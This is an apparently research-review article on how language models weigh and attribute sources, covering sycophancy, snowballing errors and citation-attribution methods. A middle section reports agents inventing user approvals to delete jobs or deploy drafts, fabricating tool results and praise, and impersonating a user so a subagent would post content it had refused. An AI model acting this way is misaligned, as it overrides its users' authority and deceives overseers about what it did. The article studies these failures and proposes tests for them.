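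They used the results to estimate how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference was modest, with the ratio of user to document influence averaging about 0.9. Training base models into assistants strengthened the preference for documents. In the Llama family, the ratio went from 1.19, which favours users, to 0.85. But when the claims referred to details of the question rather than just stating an answer, the ratio was close to 1. As in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the content of a text could matter more than its origin.

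The models were poor at telling helpful claims from misleading ones. On average, they accepted a correct claim in 78% to 90% of cases where their own answer was wrong, depending on the source and the question set. When their own answer was right and the claim was wrong, they kept their answer in only 31% to 41% of cases.

Li, Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, either on plain questions or on a mixture of all the combinations of sources. The table also gives d' and c, calculated here from their results. A hit is accepting a correct claim and a false alarm is giving up a right answer when the claim is wrong, so a negative c means the model leans towards accepting claims. The d' and c values are approximate because the hit and false-alarm rates come from different questions.

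| Model and training | Accepts correct claims | Keeps right answer against wrong claims | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 92% | 18% | 0.49 | -1.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain questions | 88% | 31% | 0.68 | -0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixture | 65% | 67% | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 86% | 25% | 0.41 | -0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain questions | 79% | 38% | 0.50 | -0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixture | 65% | 59% | 0.61 | -0.08 |

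The mixture improved discrimination somewhat, but it mainly removed the models' tendency to accept whatever they read. Both models also rejected more correct claims than before. Their scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a similar trade-off in newer models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, where sycophancy means going along with a user's false belief. The researchers attributed the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party, a credible source such as an expert, or a lookup tool. The four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, followed credible sources far more often than the user, and the user somewhat more often than the third party. Whether the user would see the reply made little difference, so a tendency to please the reader can't explain much of this.

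For most models, a user who reported a tool's answer had nearly as much influence as the tool itself. This fits Bronder's result with announced text. How a text is described seems to affect models more than the slot it is in.

A low rate of sycophancy can mean that a model rarely adopts anyone's position, even when the source is trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a trustworthy source's position in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet. In half of the questions, the trustworthy source's position would have corrected a mistake. Similarly, remedies for a model's excessive reliance on its own earlier text could make it less likely to use anything it reads.

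Neither study presented the false claim as something the assistant had written. Li, Chu and colleagues treated a model's unaided answer as its own view, but that answer didn't appear in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues also ran a version in which the model first answered correctly and then saw the false claim, so it could reread its own answer, but the false claim still came from someone else. It would be fairly easy to add a condition to their design in which the false claim appears in the assistant's turn. A guess the model made without evidence should then influence it about as much as the neutral third party's claim does. A much larger influence would suggest that the model mistook where the claim came from or trusted its own text too much.

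### Errors that return in later turns

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described "snowballing", in which a model that has stated something false goes on to write text that agrees with it. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that persist across turns. They opened each conversation with one of 950 questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and had another model write two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up and read the sources.

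In the conversations with citations, errors became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes. They report that 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again later, so the models did not repeat most of them.

In programming, the error rate fell instead. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the follow-up questions, which moved from broad requests to narrow ones that left less room for invention. But the questions could also explain the rise elsewhere, because follow-ups about law or research may well ask for details that the model doesn't know. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence that models rely on their earlier answers.

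The repeated false references are better evidence that models rely too much on what they wrote earlier, though a model could also invent the same reference twice because its weights make that title likely. Asking the follow-up question without the earlier answer would test this (removing earlier assistant turns is also a possible remedy). If the false reference disappears, the earlier answer was probably its source. A second test would put the reference in the user's message instead. If the model repeats it just as often, it is probably staying consistent with the conversation rather than giving extra weight to its own text.

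Unsupported content was much more common than invented references. On the research questions, with web search on, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference, while 51.6% had content that the cited source didn't support. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss most of these errors. In some cases, the model may have attributed knowledge from its weights to a document. Other errors are probably guesses about papers the models couldn't read, since they couldn't open PDF files from the links they found.

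*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in six-turn conversations about pictures. The third turn introduces a false premise, such as calling a cheetah in the picture a leopard. Accuracy collapsed in the third to fifth turns and recovered in the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. The models therefore still had access to the evidence but had stopped using it. The recovery is better explained by models staying consistent with the conversation than by models firmly trusting their own words, although a request to look again also hints that something is wrong. The conversations mix misleading statements by the user with false answers by the model, so they can't show which of the two lowered accuracy.

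An error of this kind can lead an agent to take a wrong action. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, include cases where an agent invents a premise while planning and then acts on it. They planted such errors in records of real agent runs and asked 14 models whether each record contained one. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese; a model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50%. The models had not produced these records in that conversation, so trust in their own words can hardly explain the misses. An invented premise is hard to spot even for an outside reader. Because Qiu and colleagues planted the errors, their results don't show how often agents make them.

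### Claims that begin in the reasoning

No experiments seem to test whether a model later attributes a claim from its own reasoning to the user, for example by writing "as you told me". The nearest evidence comes from Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*. They gave reasoning models, all now old, a list of friendships among eight people and asked whether everyone could wear one of four shirt colours without matching a friend. They also presented the same puzzle as a graph with numbered points and connections.

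The models sometimes reasoned from friendships that were not on the list and then declared a solvable puzzle impossible. With the numbered version, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and 33 of those answers would have been right if the connections it invented had been real. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may have trouble distinguishing the prompt from their own unfinished reasoning.

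Confusing its own text with the prompt can't explain how a model first invents a friendship, because at that point there is no earlier mention to confuse. Misreading or guessing is more likely, especially since the models most often invented a link between the last two people on the list. The confusion could come later, when the model returns to the invented link and treats it as given. To test for this, an experimenter could insert "suppose George and Heather are friends" into the reasoning and see whether the model later treats it as part of the puzzle. If it does, misreading the original list would not explain the error.

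However, reasoning models often recover from errors in their earlier reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts and wrong steps into the reasoning of nine open models, on problems that all nine could solve. In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered better, and early insertions did more harm. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help. When another model rephrased the reasoning without them, accuracy fell, although the content stayed the same.

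Some models even reject correct text in their own reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes inserting the correct solution into a model's unfinished reasoning as if the model had written it. In one case, the model still almost always gave a wrong answer.

Recovering from an error is easier in mathematics, though, because a false step soon conflicts with the rest of the problem. If a model assumes that shipping takes four days, nothing contradicts the assumption until a tracking result arrives.

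An experiment on such assumptions could use the delivery story. The model gets a shipping page with a dispatch date but no delivery time, and the experimenter keeps the runs in which its reasoning assumes four days. After some turns on other topics, the customer asks for a plan for the week and the basis for each date. The experimenter counts how often the model credits the four days to the customer or the page, and then repeats the last turn with these changes:

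- The reasoning is missing. If the model credits the page just as often, it probably took the four days from its weights again.
- The reasoning has six days instead of four. If the plan changes accordingly, the reasoning was the source.
- The four-day claim is in the customer's message, the page or an earlier answer instead. A new tracking result then shows how readily the model gives up the claim in each slot.

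Open models suit this test because researchers can edit their reasoning. Asking the model which text it used would not be enough. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B said it had used information such as tool outputs in about half of the cases where that information had not influenced its answer.

Experiments should test the wording of the assumption as a separate condition. If the reasoning contains "I'll assume four days" and the model later writes that the page promises four days, it has lost track of both where the claim came from and the fact that it was an assumption. If the model makes this error only when the reasoning states the four days as a fact, better labels may help less than training models to mark their guesses when they make them.

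## Reports of assistants taking their own words for the user's

A model that credits its own words to the user gets a question wrong in an experiment, but a deployed agent can also act on the mistake. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst typos in a draft article. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

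### Instructions that nobody typed

The same week, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether it should try the missing routes again, then answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" and added, in Dwyer's voice, that he would check the Paris route by hand. Dwyer had let the agent work without asking him for permission, so nothing stopped it from publishing the draft. He repaired the damage easily.

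In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive Nvidia chip) and then claimed the user had given the order. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and took its own answer for the user's approval.

Young (2026), in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, saw the problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while Claude Code was checking on training runs in a loop. Between checks, Claude Code sent itself messages that began with "Human:". Some contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them.

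A reader replied to Young with an excerpt from a session in March. Claude had asked whether to commit some work, and then received a notice that a background agent had finished an experiment. Claude wrote "Yes, please commit", added an instruction to change a default setting, and read a file before the user interrupted. When told that the user hadn't typed this, Claude called it strange and promised to disregard the message.

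In the other commit case, too, background commands had finished while Claude's question was still unanswered. The notice may have started a new turn where the user's answer would normally come, and the model may then have supplied the missing answer. Anthropic has since changed these notices to state explicitly that no human input has occurred. Anthropic said the change was meant to prevent Claude Code from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals", so the company evidently knew of the problem. The typos case may have a different cause, since Dwyer doesn't mention a background job.

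Assistants can also make this mistake about evidence. In the search company Kagi's assistant, Claude 3.7 searched the web and then kept saying in later replies that the user was "showing" it the results, as if the user were uploading the same files with every message. In a related case, a Gemini user compared two pairs of earphones. When the user asked about coffee some days later, the assistant "remembered" that they owned one of the pairs and mentioned it.

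### What developers found in their own products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes cases from staff use. In one, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. In another, it was supposed to count alerts that had gone without a human response. It reset the counter, claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!"

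Fable 5.1 probably wasn't confused in a third case, although it looks similar from outside. A subagent (a second copy of the model that the first one starts for part of a job) refused to post a code review because a message from another agent isn't the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had only said "post". Fable 5.1 had noted in its reasoning that a subagent might treat such a message as the user's instruction, so it apparently knew whose words they were and misrepresented them to get the job done. Another safeguard blocked the command.

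The invented approval could be either kind of case. Fable 5.1 had a use for the computing power that the deletion would free, and it had mentioned deleting the job before the user's actual approval message arrived. One reply to Young raises the related worry that a model no longer has to choose between obeying and cheating if it can invent a user who lets it skip a test. Whatever the cause, a harness could catch an invented quotation by searching the log for it.

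Anthropic found these behaviours to be rare. Its automated monitoring flagged the group that includes the approval and the impersonation in less than 0.01% of completions, and the group of oddities that includes the invented praise in less than 0.001%, or fewer than ten per million. The monitoring covered the company's internal traffic, so these figures may not apply to public use.

In Anthropic's simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, misrepresented files, tool results and earlier user messages less often than previous Claude models. However, the simulations include few very long sessions and little work with several agents, and some of the user reports come from these settings.

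The most clearly diagnosed case concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user describes a session with Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. After the agent offered options A, B and C, a message appeared that the user hadn't sent. It read "I choose B" in Chinese, with a date and the tags that Cursor puts around user messages.

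Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. Their program was sending the model instructions to continue after an interruption even when the model's reply was complete. The model was also copying the tags into its own output, where they could look like real user messages. The two faults created a loop that used up part of the user's paid quota. Staff later wrote that the false interruptions had become much less common, but they were still tracking the fake user messages.

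### Work that never happened

Assistants also present their own words as the output of a tool. In 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and often defended the claim when challenged. Newer models have produced a similar failure.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises complaints about agents that make several tool calls at once. If one call fails, Claude Code cancels the others, and the model gets empty results for them. Opus 4.8 then sometimes wrote the expected results as if the commands had run. In one complaint, it also made up a user instruction. Users said the problem disappeared or nearly disappeared when they switched back to Opus 4.7. This evidence is secondhand, from someone who sells a handbook on such failures, but the trigger is specific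 enough to test by cancelling a tool call on purpose and checking what the model outputs.

Anthropic has measured something close to this during training. It used an automated classifier, on tasks that its models had in common, to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. The classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for most recent models. It flags only clear cases, so it will miss some. The flagged cases may also not all be source errors. A model that falsely reports a passed test may have mistaken its own prediction for the test's output, or it may have known that it never ran the test.

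### Was it the harness?

Dwyer blames the harness for the invented user messages. He thinks Claude Code labels Claude's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the model attributes them to the user so confidently.

This suspicion is reasonable because the user label covers a lot of text that no user typed. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 Claude Code sessions and found that no person had typed 86.7% of the 17,305 user entries. Nearly all of these were tool results, which Anthropic's API treats as user messages. The agent program OpenClaw also labels messages from other sessions "user", for compatibility with model providers, and records their real origin separately. According to Anthropic (2026), text that an extension attaches to a user's prompt used to be sent as a system message, but since November it has stayed in the user's turn.

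Harnesses also misattribute messages. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for a Claude Code bug that attributed user messages to the "parent AI", the reverse of Dwyer's problem.

The main objection to his explanation is that "Please deploy" doesn't sound like reasoning or a tool result. A wrong label could explain why Claude later attributed the sentence to Dwyer, but not why it wrote a sentence in Dwyer's voice. Claude's confident attribution is also weak evidence of a wrong label, because Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh the role label. A model might therefore attribute such a sentence to the user even if the harness had labelled it correctly.

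Dwyer added some of these doubts to his article. Readers had told him of similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and a fault in Claude Code can't explain those. The problems also seemed to occur more often as a conversation approached the limit of the context window.

### Four explanations and the log

A raw log could settle much of this dispute if it contained the exact text that the harness sent to the model for each reply, with the role labels, and the exact text that the model returned. It would also need a separate record of what the user typed, because a saved transcript can be wrong. In one fault reported in OpenClaw, the program switched to a backup model and replaced the user's question in the session history with "Continue where you left off", so anyone who read that history would have thought the user wrote those words.

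Suppose the user's record doesn't contain the disputed message. The table shows what to look for in the rest of the log.

| Explanation | What the model returned | What the harness sent next |
|---|---|---|
| The harness attached the wrong label | The message as ordinary assistant text or reasoning, or no such message if another program wrote it | The message under the user label |
| The model wrote the user's next message | Its own answer, followed by a message in the user's voice | The message under the assistant label, unless the harness also made a mistake |
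| The model misread a correct transcript | A reply or action that treats its own earlier text as the user's | The earlier text under the assistant label |
| The model invented an account when challenged | No claim about the user until the challenge, then "that was your message" | A correctly labelled transcript, with the challenge at the end |

More than one explanation can be true of the same case, because they concern different steps. In the typos case, Claude may have failed to end its turn and written Dwyer's next message, which would account for "Please deploy". When Dwyer objected, the harness may have sent the sentence back under his name, or Claude may have misread it or made up an excuse without checking. Cursor's staff found both a harness fault and a model fault in one session.

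When a model writes the user's message itself, it may begin with the special marker that opens a user's turn. The software around the model normally stops at that marker and waits for input, so a message that continues past it suggests a fault in the software as well. If the model instead writes "Human:" as ordinary text, the software has no marker to stop at. The messages that Young saw may have been of this kind, but his description doesn't include the raw output.

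The log can look the same whether Claude misread the transcript or invented an account when challenged. To tell which happened, an experimenter could return to the point just before the challenge and ask neutrally who wrote "Please deploy". If Claude names the user, it has misread the transcript. If it names itself, and blames the user only when accused, it invented the account under pressure. With an open model, the experimenter could also check whether the model's internal representations of role treat the sentence as the user's.

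Some evidence suggests that models can recognise such forgeries when they look for them. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, each model rewrote the user's side of real Claude Code sessions and then tried to tell the real sessions from its own imitations. More capable models were better at this, even though they also wrote more realistic imitations. But a model comparing two versions has been alerted that one is fake, while an agent in the middle of a task gets no such warning. Wang and colleagues also found that noticing inserted text when asked had little to do with resisting it.

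Invented accounts are also more likely when the model can't see its earlier reasoning. Anthropic describes a separate fault in Claude Code that kept removing this reasoning from later requests, leaving Claude without a record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. This fault may be unrelated to the invented user messages, but it shows how hard it is to infer a cause from behaviour. Even Anthropic had trouble reproducing it at first, because two unrelated experiments interfered.

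### What case reports can establish

The reports leave little doubt that agents sometimes invent a user's instruction and act on it. They come from different people and more than one product, and developers have confirmed some of the cases. The harm so far has been small. Dwyer briefly published an embarrassing draft, and the Cursor user received about $30 in compensation and stopped using the product. But an invented instruction to delete something could destroy data, and Fable 5.1 invented an approval for a deletion.

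These reports can't be used to estimate how often assistants mistake their own words for the user's. Dwyer suspects that people notice only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad, so harmless cases would go unreported. A widely read article also encourages people to report old cases. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not for months, which could be due to a change in the software or to chance.

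The reports also can't show that Claude is worse than other companies' models. Most of the detailed ones are about Claude, but that may reflect how many people use Claude Code for long jobs and how much freedom they give it. The logs aren't directly comparable either. In the data behind *role='user' is mostly not human-typed*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex stored tool output separately from user messages, so a simple search for "user" messages that nobody typed would find far more in Claude Code than in Codex.

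A fair comparison would run several models in the same harness. Each would ask the user for permission and receive no answer, only a notice that a background job had finished. The experimenter would count how often each model approved its own request, with and without a line in the notice stating that the user hadn't replied.

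## How citation and attribution methods work

A user can check an invented approval only against the conversation, but an assistant that answers from documents can attach citations. Most citation methods can't establish that a claim came from the cited page rather than the assistant's own guess, though readers may assume it did. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two tasks that researchers call "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports a claim, and contributive attribution finds a source that influenced what the model wrote.

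Suppose an assistant misreads the sentence "Orders leave the warehouse on Friday" on a shop's page and writes that a customer's lamp arrives on Friday. No passage supports that claim, so a search for supporting text finds nothing. A search for the text that influenced the claim should find the misread sentence, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues point out in *ContextCite* (2024).

A cited document can support a claim that the model would have made without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced the claim. A citation is post-rationalised if the model reached the answer without the document and then cited it as suitable support.

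### Citations written with the answer

The usual method comes from ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023. A program numbers the retrieved passages and puts them in the prompt, along with example answers that have passage numbers in brackets after the claims. The model then writes an answer in the same format. This adds only a few tokens and requires no access to the model's internals, but models don't always follow the format. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had to drop the usual chat template because chat-trained models largely ignored the citation format when the template was used.

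The citation is itself self-generated content. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, describe the order in which a model writes:

- statement ~ p( · | documents, question, earlier statements and citations)
- citation ~ p( · | documents, question, earlier statements and citations, statement)

The sign ~ means that the model draws the text from those probabilities. The model picks a citation after it has finished the statement, so it can choose a passage that resembles the statement even if that passage did not lead to it. Wallat and colleagues accept that such a citation may be faithful, but point out that nothing guarantees it.

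*C²-Cite* (2026) trains a model to choose citations by similarity. The model writes a general citation token, and the method compares the model's internal state at that point with a representation of each source's marker, then cites the source with the closest match. This may well improve the choice of passage, but a close match is evidence that the passage supports the claim, not that it influenced what the model wrote.

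### Citations added afterwards

A program can also find sources after the answer is written, without changing the answer. It splits the answer into claims, searches a document collection for each one and attaches the best match. The model may have answered from its weights or from different documents, so the search finds a page the model used only by chance.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets. They found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, and document retrieval mattered most to citation quality in both approaches.

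Someone has to check that the cited passages support the claims. Exact quotations are the easiest to check, because a program can look for the quoted words in the source. A match proves that the quotation is genuine but not that the passage supports the claim, since a model making a claim about one parcel could quote "arrives on Friday" from a sentence about another.

For claims in the model's own words, researchers use an entailment checker, usually a small language model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, describes how its verdicts produce these scores:

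- citation recall = statements that their citations support ÷ all statements
- citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If citations support 8 of 10 statements, but only 10 of the 20 citations support the statement they follow, recall is 0.8, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

Citations can be correct without supporting the part of an answer that the user needs. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the title and the fact that the book is a novel, but none for the claim that the coma lasted three months.

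Checkers also miss errors. Abbas and colleagues changed dates in the passages and ran a checker on the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The checker gave a higher average score to claims with a date that no longer appeared in the cited passage (0.33) than to claims that nearly always matched their passage (0.21).

### Citation features from model providers

Anthropic's Citations feature splits documents into sentences. Claude writes a short pointer to the sentences it cites, and Anthropic's software turns the pointer into the quoted text and its position, such as a page number, so the quotation always matches the document. According to Anthropic, the feature never cites a document or location that the developer didn't supply, and it had higher precision and recall in the company's tests than asking for citations in the prompt. The feature doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim, and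 a developer who requires output only in JSON, a format for structured data, may get few or none.

Claude also reads text that it can't cite. Developers can give each document a title and a note about its context, but Claude can cite only the body, so a date in the title could determine the answer without appearing in a citation. The user's messages and Claude's earlier answers can't be cited either, unless the application passes them back in as documents. Claude could then quote an agent's saved guess accurately and cite it as a source.

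Each citation in OpenAI's web search gives a page's address and title and marks the part of the answer it applies to. It doesn't include the source passage, so the reader has to find it on the page. Developers can also request a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A page on that list may have influenced the answer even if it isn't cited.

Google returns a numbered list of web sources with Gemini's answers and links parts of each answer to those numbers. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes similar links to supplied documents. Cohere also lets developers choose between fast and accurate citations when they stream an answer.

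Google has a separate service for checking finished text. In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a developer submits an answer of up to 4,096 tokens and up to 200 facts. The service returns citations and a score that rises with the share of claims the facts support. It has no access to the model that wrote the answer, and a person could have written it, so the score can only measure how well the facts support the answer.

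Providers differ in what they take a citation to mean. Anthropic refers to passages that "support each claim", and Google Cloud to "supporting references". OpenAI and Cohere instead describe citations as sources that influenced the answer. OpenAI's technical reference defines a web citation as a resource "used to generate a model response", and Cohere's *Documents and Citations* states that citations show which documents the model "relied upon". Cohere's evidence is an example in which the answer agrees with the documents that emperor penguins are the tallest penguins and live in Antarctica, but the model could probably have stated this without the documents.

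### Removing passages to find what mattered

Finding out what influenced an answer requires an experiment. The simplest is leave-one-out, which removes one passage, keeps the answer fixed and calculates how probable that same answer would have been:

- score of a passage = log p(answer | all passages) - log p(answer | all passages except this one)

If removing a passage cuts the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the passage's score is 1.1, the drop in the natural logarithm of that probability. Calculating the probability of an existing answer is faster than generating a new one, but the model has to do it once for every passage. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation with approximations, such as using a smaller model as a stand-in. Smaller stand-ins produce scores that match the original model's less closely.

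ContextCite removes many passages at once. In each run it keeps or drops every passage, usually a single sentence, as if by tossing a coin, and records the probability p of the original answer. It then fits a linear model that predicts the effect of any combination of d passages:

- log(p / (1 - p)) ≈ b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wd·vd

Here v1 is 1 if the first passage stays and 0 if it goes, and the weight w1 is that passage's score. The left side is the log odds of the answer. Log odds can take any value, whereas a sum of weights could easily predict an impossible probability such as 1.3. ContextCite chooses the weights that minimise this quantity:

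- average squared error + λ · (|w1| + |w2| + ... + |wd|)

The second term is a penalty from a technique called LASSO, and λ sets its strength. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sets λ to 0.01. The penalty pushes a passage's weight to zero unless the passage clearly helps with the prediction. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are passages. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 runs for 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98.

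The predictions are also accurate on newer models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.90 for the predicted and actual effects of removals on Qwen3-32B, across three main datasets. ContextCite can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But this is an easy case, because nothing else in the context or the model's weights would lead to the same answer.

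SelfCite uses removal to choose citations. It calculates these scores for each candidate:

- necessity = log p(statement | all passages) - log p(statement | all passages except the cited ones)
- sufficiency = log p(statement | cited passages only) - log p(statement | all passages)
- reward = necessity + sufficiency

The model proposes ten citations for a statement, many of them duplicates, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer such citations, so that it could write better ones without the extra runs. On the LongBench-Cite benchmark, F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256, though on a model without citation training. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so these figures don't show whether SelfCite's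 citations are more faithful, even though it selects them for influence.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure the average effect of adding a passage across every possible order of adding the passages. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), computing these values is feasible only for a small number of documents. Ten passages have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

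All these methods can overlook the model's own text as a source. To score one statement in an answer, they keep everything the model wrote before it. If an answer gives the date as Friday in its first line and again in its last, the shipping page will probably get little credit for the last line, because the model can copy from the first. The same applies to a date the model worked out in its reasoning. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a source as any part of the context, so an experimenter could include the assistant's earlier messages among the sources to remove. A high score for one of those messages would suggest that the claim came from the model's own guess.

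### Comparing probabilities with and without the context

One can also remove all the documents at once and look only at the word in question:

- change = log p(date | documents, question) - log p(date | question)

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. A large change means the documents made the date much more likely, while a small one means the model could have produced it without them. Looking at the date alone helps because a sentence has a dozen or so tokens, and the others mostly add noise.

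In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the probabilities of all possible next words, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence to find the sentences that matter most. This divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The method needs no training and, unlike ContextCite, no fitted model.

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods and found that the contrast at the date itself was best at distinguishing between answers from memory and answers from documents. But they warn that this contrast measures what information the model had rather than what information it used.

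### Matches with training text

When the documents seem to have had no influence, the training data is the next place to look. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in the training text of the institute's open OLMo models. It looks them up in an index, so the model doesn't have to run again.

An exact match with a training document shows that the model had the chance to learn those words. But a common phrase may appear in thousands of training documents, and the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded one or read it in the user's message. Worledge and colleagues therefore treat exact matching and influence as separate tests, and suggest requiring both before concluding that a model has memorised a text. Methods that estimate the influence of training documents also sometimes flag documents that have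 nothing to do with the answer.

### What each method costs and needs

Some of these methods address which source an answer used, with the limits given in the table. None is designed to determine who wrote a text or which role the transcript assigns to it.

| Method | Extra work | Access needed | Does it identify the source used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation written with the answer | A few more tokens | Text only | No, only the source the model names |
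| Search afterwards | One search per claim | Answer and a document collection | No, only possible support |
| Exact quotation | A text search | Answer and documents | No, only where the words appear |
| Entailment checker | One run of a small model per claim and passage | Answer and documents | No, only support |
| Leave-one-out | One run per passage | Probability of a given answer | Yes, if nothing else supplies the same fact |
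| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs | Probability of a given answer | Yes, with some allowance for repetition |
| Shapley values | Up to 2^d runs for d passages | Probability of a given answer | Yes, with credit shared between repeated passages |
| SelfCite | Two runs per candidate, none after training | Probabilities, plus weights for training | Partly, through the choice of citation |
| With and without the context | One or two runs | Probability of each token | Partly: it shows whether the model needed the documents |
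| Matching training text | An index lookup | Training data | No, only where the words appear |

Abbas and colleagues point out that developers of closed models generally don't release the probabilities these methods need. A user of such a model can still remove a passage and ask again, which shows whether the answer changes but not how close it came to changing.

### Two passages with the same date

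Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. A guidebook and a newspaper article in the context both give 1932, and the model answers 1932. The table shows made-up probabilities of that answer for two models, one of which learned the year in training.

| Passages in the context | Model that doesn't know the year | Model that knows the year |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 95% |
| Guidebook only | 95% | 95% |
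| Article only | 95% | 95% |
| Neither | 5% | 90% |

When two passages contain the same information, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, as if neither mattered, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing an agent changes nothing if a duplicate can do its work.

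Removing both passages makes the answer 19 times less likely for the model that hasn't memorized the year, so the passages did matter. The score is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which Shapley values split equally, giving each passage 1.47. ContextCite also detects their effect, because its random runs drop both passages a quarter of the time. Without the penalty, it gives each a weight of 2.94 on the log-odds scale.

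SelfCite scores necessity and sufficiency separately. The guidebook has a necessity of 0 because the article can replace it. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is high because the guidebook alone makes the answer as likely as the full context does. An irrelevant passage would have a sufficiency of -2.94. Low necessity with high sufficiency therefore suggests that another source in the context repeats the same information.

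Trinh and colleagues found this pattern in real passages. They gave Qwen3-32B six passages per question and ranked them with a removal method called TracLLM. The top three alone recovered the full benefit of the context, but removing them lost only 44% of that benefit.

ContextCite does worse when more passages repeat the same fact, which matters for web search because many pages do. If five passages give 1932, only one combination in 32 leaves out all of them. Each passage's weight falls to 0.37, and 32 random runs have a 36% chance of never including that combination.

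For the model that knows the year, the answer stays 90% likely even when both passages are removed, so the score is only 0.05. ContextCite gives each passage a weight of 0.37, the same as when five passages repeat the year for a model that doesn't know it. A low score can therefore mean that the fact is well documented, that the model knew it, or that the passage is irrelevant. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the passages, because the model may have read the year in the guidebook but not needed it. An earlier answer that contains the year can hide the passages' influence in the same way, unless the experimenter removes that answer too.

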